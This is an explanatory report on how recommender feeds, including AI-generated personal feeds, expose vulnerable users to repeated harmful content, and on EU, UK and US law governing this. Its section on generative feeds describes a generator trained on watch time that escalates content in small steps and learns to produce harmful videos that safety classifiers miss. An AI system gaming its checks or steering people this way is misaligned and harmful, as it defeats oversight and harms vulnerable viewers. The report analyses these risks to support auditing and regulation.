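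On the court's reasoning, a flag for a probable eating disorder would very likely be health data, even if two flags in three were wrong. The platform would then probably have to ask teenagers for explicit consent before looking for signs of illness. The teenagers whom inference is supposed to reach, those who don't think they are ill, might well refuse. Those who agree could often just tell the platform what they need. The GDPR has other exceptions, including one for laws that serve a substantial public interest, so legislators could permit this kind of screening.

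It is less clear whether an ordinary viewing history is health data. Someone who watches sixty dieting videos may be ill, preparing for a wedding or studying nutrition, so the videos are weaker evidence about their health than an order for medicine.

The rules on advertising are stricter. Platforms should never show ads targeted using sensitive data, according to a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together national privacy regulators. So a platform that had consent to infer an eating disorder for someone's protection still could not use that inference to target them with ads for diet pills. Under the board's draft guidelines, showing someone particular content could also count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the consequences are serious. The board gives no example involving mental health, but removing recovery videos from someone's feed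 for months because of a hidden flag might qualify.

Online platforms are already banned from targeting ads at minors or using sensitive data to target ads. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend these bans to other companies. The Commission's preferred option had also included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). That article might not cover an ad aimed at adults who had just gone through a breakup. The proposal also says that companies needn't process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This avoids pushing them towards more profiling, but a company that doesn't check who is vulnerable is also less likely to break the rules that depend on what it knows.

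EU governments have backed a proposed GDPR exception for sensitive data used to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that the reform would weaken protection for sensitive data, including inferred data. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

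### Checking a video against one person's needs

*SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) avoids guessing who is vulnerable by starting from a written profile of the person. It treats a video's safety as dependent on the viewer and the context. A video about hospitals might comfort a former nurse with dementia but distress a child recovering from surgery.

When the person asks for a video, a language model first rates the request's risk, and riskier requests need a caregiver's approval. The system retrieves three to five candidates from a source such as YouTube and writes five or six questions based on the profile. For someone with dementia who is sensitive to noise and wants videos about cars, one question might be whether the video contains loud engines or screeching tyres. A second model answers the questions using the images and sound from a video's first five minutes, with timestamps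 as evidence. SafeScreen rejects any video that fails and shows the first one that passes.

The researchers tested the system on 30 invented profiles of people with dementia, with three requests each. It screened an average of 1.35 videos for simple and moderate requests and 2.05 for high-risk ones. They report that its choices differed from YouTube's top search result in 80–93% of cases, and take this as evidence that it filters out unsuitable videos.

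The figure doesn't support that conclusion. Even when SafeScreen accepted the first video it screened, and so rejected nothing, its choice differed from YouTube's top result 79% of the time. Most of the difference must therefore come from how it searched for candidates. A better test would count how many unsuitable videos it let through.

A language model gave SafeScreen's decisions an average of 4.42 out of 5 for how well they followed from the evidence. Two researchers with a background in dementia care gave an average of 3.5 on a sample of 18 cases. Nobody measured whether the chosen videos left a real patient calmer. A problem after the fifth minute would also go unnoticed.

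The approach could still suit someone recovering from an eating disorder. Their profile might rule out calorie counts and body comparisons but allow recovery stories that contain neither, which an ordinary filter might remove. But it would check each video separately, so it could approve forty recovery stories in a row. It would also be expensive for a feed, since 400 videos a day would mean at least 2,000 questions per user. And a profile that lists a person's diagnosis and triggers would be even more useful to an unscrupulous advertiser than a simple flag.

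### Whose choice is it?

Even if a platform could identify vulnerable people perfectly, some of them wouldn't want its help. People in recovery have told interviewers that they value supportive posts and save them for difficult moments. A filter that reduced all content about eating disorders would take away posts they had chosen, on the grounds that they were too ill to choose. If the platform didn't tell them, they would have no chance to object. Hiding posts for someone's own good isn't manipulation under the working definition, but the platform could be wrong about what is good for them.

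Others have said they couldn't escape this material or found it too compelling to scroll past. For them, leaving the feed alone hardly respects their choices, because the recommender is already responding to a pause they may regret. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, similarly argues that the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act puts all the responsibility on the user, when the apps are designed to undermine that choice.

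The two groups may include the same people at different times. On a good day, someone could decide they want recovery stories but no diet tips, and ask the platform to keep that setting for a month. If they tried to change it on a bad evening, they might have to wait a day. The platform would be holding them to their own decision, and wouldn't need to infer anything about their health.

This wouldn't help people who never ask. For them, a platform could combine a mild cap for everyone with a simple offer to change the feed. If the platform inferred who is vulnerable at all, it could use the inference only to decide when to make that offer, with the user's consent where the law requires it. In the example, 48,500 teenagers would get an offer they didn't need, which most could dismiss in a second. The offer should mention the videos and not the person, because "Would you like fewer videos about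 weight?" reveals much less to someone looking over a teenager's shoulder than a question about eating disorders. The platform would also have to keep the inference away from its advertising business and let outside auditors check that it had.

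## What changes when each item is generated for the user?

An ordinary recommender can show someone a video slightly sadder than the last only if somebody has uploaded one. A generative feed doesn't have this limit, because a model synthesises its items. In its strongest form, it makes each item for one user.

### What exists in late 2026

People use similar words for three different kinds of feed. In a shared feed, users post videos they made with AI, and a recommender chooses among them as usual. In a restyled feed, software alters existing posts to suit the viewer. In a personal feed, a model makes each item for a single viewer, and no one else has to see it.

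Meta's Vibes is a shared feed of short AI-generated videos that began in September 2025 inside the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes the videos as coming "from creators and communities" and says the feed becomes more personalised over time. Users can make a video from scratch or remix one they have seen. The feed reached Europe in November 2025, according to Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025), and Social Media Today reports that Meta has also tested a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Posts are public and appear in other people's feeds, according to a Meta help page, so a popular AI-generated video can still have many viewers.

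OpenAI's Sora app was also a shared feed, with clips of about ten seconds. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September as the end date for the service that let other software use Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power.

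In August 2026, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* described the US launch of Pocket, a feed of small AI-generated games that people make, share and remix. The article also listed Vibes among Meta's current experiments.

So far, restyling is mainly a tool that people choose to use. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's new AI option allows remixes of public IG posts*, reports that people can bring public Instagram posts into Meta's image generator and remix them. The generator also draws on Instagram for social context, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. A feed that restyled posts automatically for each viewer would be much more personal.

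Mark Zuckerberg predicted on an earnings call that Meta's apps would soon have an AI that understands people and could "generate great personalized content for you", according to Meta's transcript. Fortune (2026) reports that he also spoke of tailoring future feeds to people's "unique personal goals". The closest thing to a personal feed that Meta or OpenAI has released may be ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in 2025 to write personal briefings.

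Generated advertising is harder to classify as shared or personal. Zuckerberg said in late 2026 that nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI creative tools, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. If an advertiser makes one ad with these tools and shows it to 100,000 people, the ad is a shared item. If the advertiser makes 500 versions and the ad system picks one for each viewer, each version reaches 200 people on average, which is much closer to a personal ad.

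| Product | Who makes an item | Who sees it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibes | Users, with AI | The public | Running as of August |
| Sora app | Users, with AI | Other users | Closed in April |
| Pocket | Users, with AI | Other users | In the US since August |
| AI remixes of Instagram posts | A user, from somebody else's post | Whoever the user shares it with | Available since July |
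| Meta's AI ad tools | Advertisers, with AI | Whoever the ad reaches | In wide use |
| ChatGPT Pulse | A model | One user | Launched in 2025 |
| Personalised content in Meta's apps | A model | Probably one user | Predicted by Zuckerberg |

The research literature can make feeds that generate items for each user seem more common than they are. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "generative recommendation" for any recommender that uses generative techniques, and notes that others reserve the term for systems that produce recommendations in one step, without scoring each candidate. A system can meet either definition and still recommend only videos that people uploaded.

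### How the loop would work

In *Generative Recommendation*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed GeneRec, an early design for a recommender that makes its own items. They argued that a catalogue may contain nothing to meet a particular wish, such as a music video by a certain singer in a certain style, and that clicks are a slow way for people to express what they want.

GeneRec adds a generator to the usual recommender. An "instructor" module reads the user's requests and past behaviour, determines whether to generate anything, and produces guidance for the generator. An "AI editor" can then alter an existing video, for instance by cutting it into clips on different themes for different users, or an "AI creator" can make a new one. The new video may be ranked alongside human-made ones, or it can go straight to the user if they have clearly asked for it or rejected human-made videos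 many times.

The last rule could backfire if someone pressed "Not interested" on one dieting video after another. Those presses could prompt the system to start generating videos, and if it treated the seconds before each press as a sign of interest, the new videos might be about dieting too.

Parts of the design now exist in separate products. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) describes new Facebook controls that work much like the instructor. Users can say in their own words what they want more or less of, and a language model helps adjust the recommendations within the same session. Facebook still selects from existing posts. Video generators can now produce sound along with the pictures, as Meta's Muse Video does.

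In GeneRec, clicks and watch time guide the generator and help to judge its output. A newer system could also train the generator on them directly. Developers already train generators on people's ratings of their output, and watch time could take the place of a rating. The full loop would then have four steps:

1. The generator makes a video from z, the system's current description of the user.
2. The user watches for a while, and the system records the watch time as a reward.
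3. The system updates z, as an ordinary recommender would.
4. From time to time, the system adjusts the generator so that it makes more of whatever earned high rewards from users with a similar z.

Let r(x, u) be the reward that video x would earn from user u. An ordinary recommender can do no better than the best video in its catalogue C, while a generator can do as well as the best video in G, the set of everything it can make. If G includes everything in C, then

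highest r(x, u) in G ≥ highest r(x, u) in C

Today's generators don't satisfy that condition. They can't film a friend's birthday party or report what happened in a football match. Generation is therefore likely to have the largest advantage for videos whose appeal doesn't depend on being real, which might include a good deal of content about ideal bodies.

The description z could also become more revealing. In some regions, Meta can use people's interactions with its AI products to personalise content and ads. Asking an image tool to make your waist smaller is much less ambiguous than pausing on a weight-loss video. A careful platform could use such requests to distinguish people who are distressed from people who are looking for help, but a platform could also use them to sell diet products.

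### Small permitted steps

Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how strongly a video idealises thinness, and the platform bans anything above 0.6. A user sees videos at 0.2 and would watch slightly longer at each higher level. If the only other uploaded videos that suit this user score 0.7, an ordinary recommender can't show anything stronger without breaking the rule. A generator can make videos at 0.22, 0.24 and so on, reaching 0.6 in 20 steps, and a classifier that checks each video separately would correctly pass all of them.

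The system would learn this slowly from one person's behaviour. Suppose each step of 0.02 adds 0.2 seconds to the average watch time, and individual watch times have a standard deviation of eight seconds. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take 25,600 views at each level. A jump of 0.2, which adds two seconds, would take only 256 views at each level, or about two and a half days for someone who watches 200 videos a day. The system could drift upwards sooner by acting on weaker evidence, though many of its steps would go the wrong way.

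The greater risk is probably that the system would learn from millions of users which direction holds people's attention, then lead one person that way in steps tailored to them. If this misled and harmed the person, it could be manipulation through both sequence and targeting.

Training can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of harmful videos. If the system keeps making new versions of a harmful video until one passes, and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is

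1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Versions of the same video would tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real chance could be much lower. But if the system is rewarded only for videos that pass, training will favour whatever the classifier misses. A person who uploads videos can also exploit what it misses, but has to make each video.

Wang and colleagues proposed checks for bias, privacy, safety, authenticity, legal compliance and identifiability (whether people can tell AI-made items from human-made ones, for instance by a digital watermark). Under safety, they said that a video generated for teenagers shouldn't contain anything unhealthy. These checks all concern the content of single items, so like ordinary moderation, they would miss manipulation through sequence and targeting.

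### What moderators would lose

User reports would become much less useful. Suppose one viewer in a thousand reports a certain kind of video. A shared video with 50,000 viewers gets about 50 reports, and if moderators remove it early, they prevent most of the views. If 50,000 videos are each generated for one viewer, they also get about 50 reports in total, but each report concerns a video that its only viewer has already seen. The company could still learn something by grouping the reports by theme or by the instructions used to generate the videos.

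On TikTok, a video can come to a moderator's attention because it is popular. A video generated for one user would never get more than a few views, so moderators would not find it this way. Platforms also keep digital fingerprints of removed items so they can block copies. A newly generated video has no earlier copy to match, though software could still look for videos that closely resemble known ones.

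Suppose a million people each watch 200 videos a day generated just for them. If human moderators can check 1,000 videos, they will see 0.0005% of them, and each check will cover only one view. Moderators could still estimate how common harmful videos are reasonably well from a random sample of that size, since the margin of error depends mainly on sample size, but they could hardly protect people by checking videos by hand.

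Outside researchers would have even more trouble. Kaplan and colleagues could compare skipping with "Not Interested" because they gave several TikTok accounts the same history. If each video were generated for one user, two accounts might never see the same video, so researchers couldn't replay one user's history through ordinary use of the app. They would have to compare themes and severity across accounts, which would make them rely more on classifiers. The generator's randomness would also add to the variation between accounts, so they would need more accounts than existing audits have used.

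Viewers would also find it harder to compare notes. A teenager can send a friend a link to a disturbing video, and a parent can look at who posted it and what else they have made. A video generated for one viewer has no such history. If the app let people share it, Wang and colleagues warn that an item generated from somebody's personal data could leak that data to others who see it.

### What the provider could do better

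A company that runs a personal feed also has far more control than one that depends on uploads. It can record every instruction to the generator and stop a video before anyone sees it. It knows where every video came from, and it can't blame an uploader for what the video contains.

Most importantly, a system that generates items can check a sequence before showing it. It could plan the next 20 videos, then revise the plan if too many were about dieting or if the content became steadily more severe. An ordinary recommender can do some of this, but capping dieting videos worsens its recommendations more when it has few good replacements. A generator can make replacements to suit the user. It could also follow instructions such as "no calorie counts and no body comparisons", which would help because many recovery posts contain both.

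However, it couldn't replace the recovery stories, which are encouraging partly because somebody really did get better. Viewers who believed an invented patient's story would take it as evidence of a recovery that never happened, and those who didn't believe it might find it worthless.

Planning 20 videos at a time also makes the feed slower to react. If someone becomes distressed at the third video, the remaining 17 may no longer suit them, so the system would have to revise and recheck the plan during the session. A company would also have to want these checks, since it could use the same planning to keep someone watching until two in the morning.

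Cost may limit personal video feeds for now. Suppose a clip costs ten cents to generate. If 50,000 people watch it, the cost per view is negligible, but generating 200 personal clips a day for one user would cost $20 a day. Text, still images and small edits to existing videos are cheaper, so personal feeds may well use those first. Advertisers can afford to spend more per view than a platform can on entertainment, at least when a sale is worth enough.

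### How advertising could close the loop

An advertiser who generates several ads, sees which one sells best and asks for more like it is already running a version of the loop, with a person deciding what to generate next. Meta is introducing tools that help advertisers "translate performance data into their creative decisions", in Zuckerberg's words. If software made those decisions too, the ads could run without anyone reading them first.

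Generating each ad for its viewer would change the dispute over whether Facebook let advertisers target people who felt insecure. An advertiser could ask a generator for the ads that sell the most diet products to adults. The system might learn to write reassuring ads for one group and shaming ads for another because each group responds to them, without anyone having described either group as vulnerable. Each ad could be accurate and permitted. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to compare the ads that different people received for the same product.

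### What the evidence covers

Meta says its ad models and "AI-driven user understanding" contributed to an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook ads and a 15.7% increase in conversions, which are purchases or other actions that advertisers want, according to TheWrap. Those figures don't show that generated ads work better, because Meta credits the models that analyze users and choose ads for them. In an early Instagram trial, using language models to infer people's preferences raised conversions in advertisers' apps by 1%. This trial is closer to the first part of the loop because it concerns the description z, but the effect was modest and didn't require the system to generate an ad.

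In their GeneRec experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether the AI tools of the time could edit and create short videos. They found that the tools could do some of the tasks and called the results promising. The experiments tested feasibility, so they don't show how personalized videos would affect people who watched them for weeks.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, studied what happens over time when language models become part of a recommender. They found 116 such studies at leading conferences, rising from four in 2023 to 40 in 2025, with another 39 by May 2026. In these studies, language models invented extra training data, wrote profiles of users and items, chose recommendations, explained them, or coordinated the whole process. None of these roles involves making the video or post itself. (The search terms concerned language models, so it could have missed work on generating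 images and video.)

Park and colleagues took records of people's choices and divided the later part into periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had actually consumed. The researchers added these items to the user's history and let the system learn from them before the next period. The language models could amplify the advantage of already popular items, and the details they invented added false signals. Over time, recommendations became more polarised and reinforced themselves.

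By default, the simulated users accepted everything the system recommended. The simulation could also mix in a share of people's real choices, but users still couldn't react to a recommendation by skipping it. This resembles an audit with a bot that blindly follows recommendations, so it may exaggerate how far a real person's feed would drift. The experiment is still a useful warning about profiles. If a language model wrongly writes that someone is anxious about their weight, an ordinary recommender can only look for existing videos that match, while a generator could make any number of new ones.

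The popularity of AI-made feeds is weak evidence in either direction. When Meta announced a separate app for Vibes, it reported "strong early traction" but gave no figures. Sora's app lasted about six months, but its demand for computing power is enough to explain the closure, whether or not people had tired of it. Both were also shared feeds, rather than feeds generated for each user.

To isolate the effect of personal generation, researchers could randomly assign adults to one of two feeds that used the same generator, covered the same harmless themes and updated equally often. One group would see videos made for them, and the other would see the best matches from a pool of videos made for other people. If the first group watched for longer, personal generation would be the likely reason. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,600 people in each group. To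 test persuasion, the videos could argue for a low-stakes opinion, and the researchers could measure participants' views before, afterwards and a month later.

Comparing a personal feed with TikTok would answer a different question, because the two would differ in quality, novelty and the appeal of real people, and any of these could affect how long somebody watched.

### What an audit would have to record

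An auditor would need to reconstruct what one person saw and why the system made it. For each item, the company should keep:

- the item, or everything needed to make it again, including the model version, instructions, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the generator's random choices)
- the description of the user at that moment, and what had changed since the previous item
- the versions that the system generated but didn't show, with the results of each check
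- the time, the item's place in the session and the user's response
- the reward that the system calculated from the response, and any training that used it

The rejected versions could show whether the generator was learning to get round the checks. If the share of blocked videos fell from 10% to 1%, the generator might have become safer, or it might have learned to make harmful videos that the classifier misses. Human reviewers could tell which had happened by looking at a sample of the videos that passed.

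Keeping every video could be expensive. If each user watched 200 clips a day at 2 megabytes a clip, a million users would produce 400 terabytes a day. At 5 kilobytes a clip, the other records would add only one terabyte a day. A company could keep those records for everyone and the videos for a random sample of users. It would also have to keep old versions of the model, since a prompt and a seed are useless without the model that used them.

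With such records, auditors could run tests that are impossible on an ordinary feed. They could take one user's description, remove the line about weight worries, and regenerate the next 200 videos with the same seeds. Any consistent difference would be direct evidence of targeting, and much easier to interpret than the results for weight-loss usernames in *Deadly by Design*. They could also run the generator with its learning switched off and compare the two sequences. If only the learning version moved steadily towards more severe videos, the response loop would be the cause.

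These tests would need simulated viewers to continue a session past the first few videos, because no real person would have responded to the new ones. The longer the simulated session, the more the result would depend on the auditors' assumptions about how people behave.

The records would be extremely sensitive because they would hold people's requests, reactions and inferred weaknesses in one place. Wang and colleagues suggest that a platform might delete generated items after the user has seen them, to stop anyone reusing them in an inappropriate context. Deletion would protect privacy but destroy much of the evidence. The platform could instead withdraw each item from circulation and, for a fixed period, keep a locked copy that only auditors and the person who saw it could open.

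Sora's closure shows why the period needs to be fixed in advance. OpenAI offered users an export of the content they had created and said it would later delete all data associated with their use of the service. If a company closed a personal feed on those terms, people could keep the videos they had asked for but might lose the record of what the system had chosen to make for them.

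## What does the law require about repeated and cumulative exposure?

A law can regulate individual posts, whole feeds or the design of a service. Rules about posts do little for someone whose feed contains only permitted videos, because a regulator can't identify a post that should have been removed. The European Union mainly regulates design, the United Kingdom starts with categories of content, and American courts and states are testing several approaches.

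### The EU's duties to assess and reduce risk

The Digital Services Act has two sets of duties that could cover a dieting feed. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. It exempts only micro and small enterprises, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

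Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to the largest services, such as TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Under Article 34, these companies must assess risks from "the design or functioning" of the service, including its algorithms. The risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on minors and serious harm to anyone's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find.

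Article 34 concerns the design of the service, so a feed can be a problem even if every post in it is lawful and follows the platform's rules. The risk has to be systemic, but it needn't affect most users. If 1% of a platform's 100 million users had feeds full of dieting videos, a million people would be at risk, even though prevalence might be very low.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms can comply with Article 28. They recommend, among other measures, adapting recommender systems to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content. The guidelines aren't binding, but they serve as a reference for judging compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*. A platform can ignore a particular recommendation if it protects minors well enough in another way.

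### The Commission's case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission applied these duties to repetition itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the harm as "endless and repeated exposure" to content about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's fuller account, relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), also mentions weight loss. According to the Commission, when someone repeatedly watches or likes such videos, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more.

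The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm could lead people into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them were not effective. The Commission said that TikTok's efforts to diversify feeds did not sufficiently reduce repetition, and that the "not interested" button might not be enough to change a feed because the algorithm prioritized viewing time.

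Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said they had deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. They argued that such videos could seem harmless individually but cause harm when shown repeatedly. TikTok therefore couldn't answer the accusation by removing more prohibited posts, which makes the case unusually relevant to sequence-level manipulation. The officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere.

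The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. TikTok has the right to examine the Commission's file, but outsiders can't yet judge the tests, and knowing the number of videos doesn't help them much without the number of accounts.

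The finding about the "not interested" button is also less favorable than that of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the button often worked better than skipping. Both could be right if the button stops working after a while, as officials told reporters, because a test of a few hundred videos might not detect the change.

TikTok rejected the findings. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that the company gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

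The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time could help people with eating disorders a lot if, as Griffiths and colleagues suspect, viewing time is what keeps dieting videos in their feeds. It would help less if searches or follows matter more.

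### Addictive design is a separate complaint

The Commission's earlier findings were about features that keep people using an app, regardless of what they watch. In February 2026, it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

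In July 2026, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. It calls for Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement.

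Some of these changes could reduce cumulative exposure by reducing total viewing. If 60% of someone's feed is dieting videos, watching 100 videos a day instead of 200 cuts the number about dieting from 120 to 60, but the share stays at 60%. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, and that investigation was still open in July.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta decision contestable and argues that it makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic act. One difficulty is that Articles 34 and 35 don't ban infinite scroll or any other particular feature. To require a company to turn one off, the Commission has to explain why lesser measures would not be effective.

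All of these findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms one, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By 6 November 2026, only the advertising transparency part of the TikTok investigation had closed, with TikTok making binding commitments in December 2025, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026).

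### A proposed European rule on engagement signals

On 17 September 2026, the Commission also proposed a more specific law for minors, the KIDS Act. Article 9 would prohibit social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire reports that the safety rules would apply unless the platform had established that a user was over 18.

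Another provision would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired it. Its effect would depend largely on how courts read "solely". A platform that gave 95% of its ranking weight to watch time and 5% to interests a teenager had selected would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the feed might hardly change.

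The largest platforms would have to prove compliance through independent audits, according to National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*. Even full compliance wouldn't prove that a platform had met all its duties to minors under the Digital Services Act. The proposal could change before it becomes law.

### The United Kingdom starts from content

Under section 234 of the UK's Online Safety Act, harm can arise from the nature of content, the fact of its dissemination or the manner of its dissemination. The Act's example of harmful manner is "content repeatedly sent to an individual by one person or by different people". "Manner of its dissemination" is broad enough to cover repetition in a feed, although the example seems to fit a campaign of abusive messages better than a recommender.

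The duties to protect children still depend first on the kind of content. The strictest apply to pornography and to content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Others apply to content such as bullying and violent material. A platform must also consider any other kind of content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" in the UK.

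Ofcom, the regulator, has identified two such kinds of content, one that stigmatises body types and one that promotes depression or despair. It also recognises "cumulative harm", which can come from seeing harmful content repeatedly or from seeing harmful combinations of content. Platforms are supposed to consider this when they assess risks to children. The "binge periods" that concerned the coroner in Molly Russell's case are a clear example of cumulative harm.

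Ofcom's children's codes took effect in July 2025. Where a recommender poses a medium or high risk, they call for the platform to keep the most harmful kinds of content out of children's feeds and to limit other harmful kinds. Large services should also let children give negative feedback on what the feed shows them. Companies may use other measures that meet the same legal duties.

These measures could reduce repetition of adjacent content that falls into one of Ofcom's categories. But a mild video about losing weight before a wedding doesn't stigmatise anyone's body or encourage an eating disorder, and the codes set no numerical limit on how many such videos a child can see. Ofcom would need to argue that the videos were harmful in combination, and the recommender measures give it a much weaker basis for that than for a case about a prohibited post.

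The Act also protects adults less than it protects children. It requires the largest services to offer adults tools to reduce their exposure to content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but adults have to choose to use them. The European Commission's case against TikTok covers vulnerable adults as well as minors.

Ofcom's fines in 2025, the first under the Act, mostly concerned age checks and failures to answer its requests for information, so they didn't test how the law applies to a repetitive feed. The UK has since begun moving towards restricting children's access to social media, according to Mondaq's *EU Kids Act*. Such restrictions would apply to accounts and wouldn't change the feeds of people old enough to have one.

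### American juries and the design of an app

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post, because courts can't treat the platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. A parent who sued Instagram for showing their child a harmful post would therefore usually lose.

Plaintiffs try to avoid this obstacle with a design-defect theory. They argue that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and weak parental controls make the company's product dangerous whatever the posts contain. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an important precedent, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The claim was about a feature that Snap had made, so it didn't treat the company as the publisher of anyone's post.

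In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health when she was a child. The jury awarded her $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including problems at home, and YouTube said it was not a social media service. Both companies said they would appeal.

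The jury decided that the companies had been careless in designing their services and had failed to warn about the dangers. Because of Section 230, the court told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content the plaintiff had watched. The verdict therefore supports the claim that features encouraging heavy use can harm someone. It doesn't establish that a run of dieting videos is more harmful than a run of cooking videos, because the jury wasn't supposed to consider that difference.

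The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. That case mainly concerned child sexual exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety, so it has less to do with repeated exposure. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

Other American cases have ended in settlements. Mondaq reports that a settlement with Meta includes default time limits and safer default settings. European officials said that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama addresses the recommender less deeply than their own case does. Settlements can change a product sooner than an appeal can, but they don't establish whether the legal theory is sound.

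### Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

The recommender is the hardest feature to fit into the design-defect theory because all it does is choose among other people's posts. In 2023, the federal judge overseeing a large group of similar lawsuits allowed claims about defects such as inadequate parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement. A plaintiff could therefore have a stronger case about a missing time limit than about the feed itself.

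Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, because the recommendation was the company's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another court held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had promoted extremist content.

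If a feed is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them as expressive, at least when the platform applies its own standards. The Court said it was not deciding about feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

This is slightly awkward for companies, because the more they describe a dieting feed as an automatic response to what the user watches, the less it looks like an editor's choice. But a real feed also reflects the platform's rules on prohibited and age-restricted posts, so a court might well decide that it isn't a response to the user's behaviour alone.

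### California regulates the feed directly

Some states have tried to avoid the dispute over individual posts by restricting personalised feeds themselves. California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, prohibits covered platforms from providing an "addictive feed" or autoplay to users under 16. National Law Review's *California Enacts Covered Platform Age Restrictions and Establishes e-Safety Advisory Commission* quotes the definition, which includes feeds that select several pieces of media for a user, "either concurrently or sequentially", based on information associated with the user or their device.

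The law therefore applies to the feed as a whole, but it doesn't regulate what the sequence contains. A personalised feed of cooking videos counts as addictive, while a feed outside the definition could show sixty dieting videos in a row. An enforcer doesn't have to prove harm or a repeated theme.

A negligent violation can cost a platform up to $25,000 per affected minor, so one affecting 40,000 minors could in theory cost $1 billion. The actual penalty would probably be lower, because a court must consider how severe the violation was and whether the platform tried to comply.

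Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging the law in federal court. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, Calvert (2026) argues that the courts should block it. The law is arguably too broad, since it would take a personalised feed away from the 15-year-old runner as well as the teenager with the dieting feed. Its supporters can reply that it is easier to enforce than a rule about themes and doesn't require the state to decide which lawful videos are bad for children.

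Congress had considered bills to protect minors online but hadn't passed any when National Law Review published *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). Many similar state laws face court challenges, so a platform's obligations may depend on where the user lives and which court has ruled most recently.

### The evidence each law demands

The laws differ a good deal in what an enforcer or a plaintiff would have to prove.

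| Law | Legal unit | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Design and functioning of the service | An inadequate risk assessment or inadequate measures |
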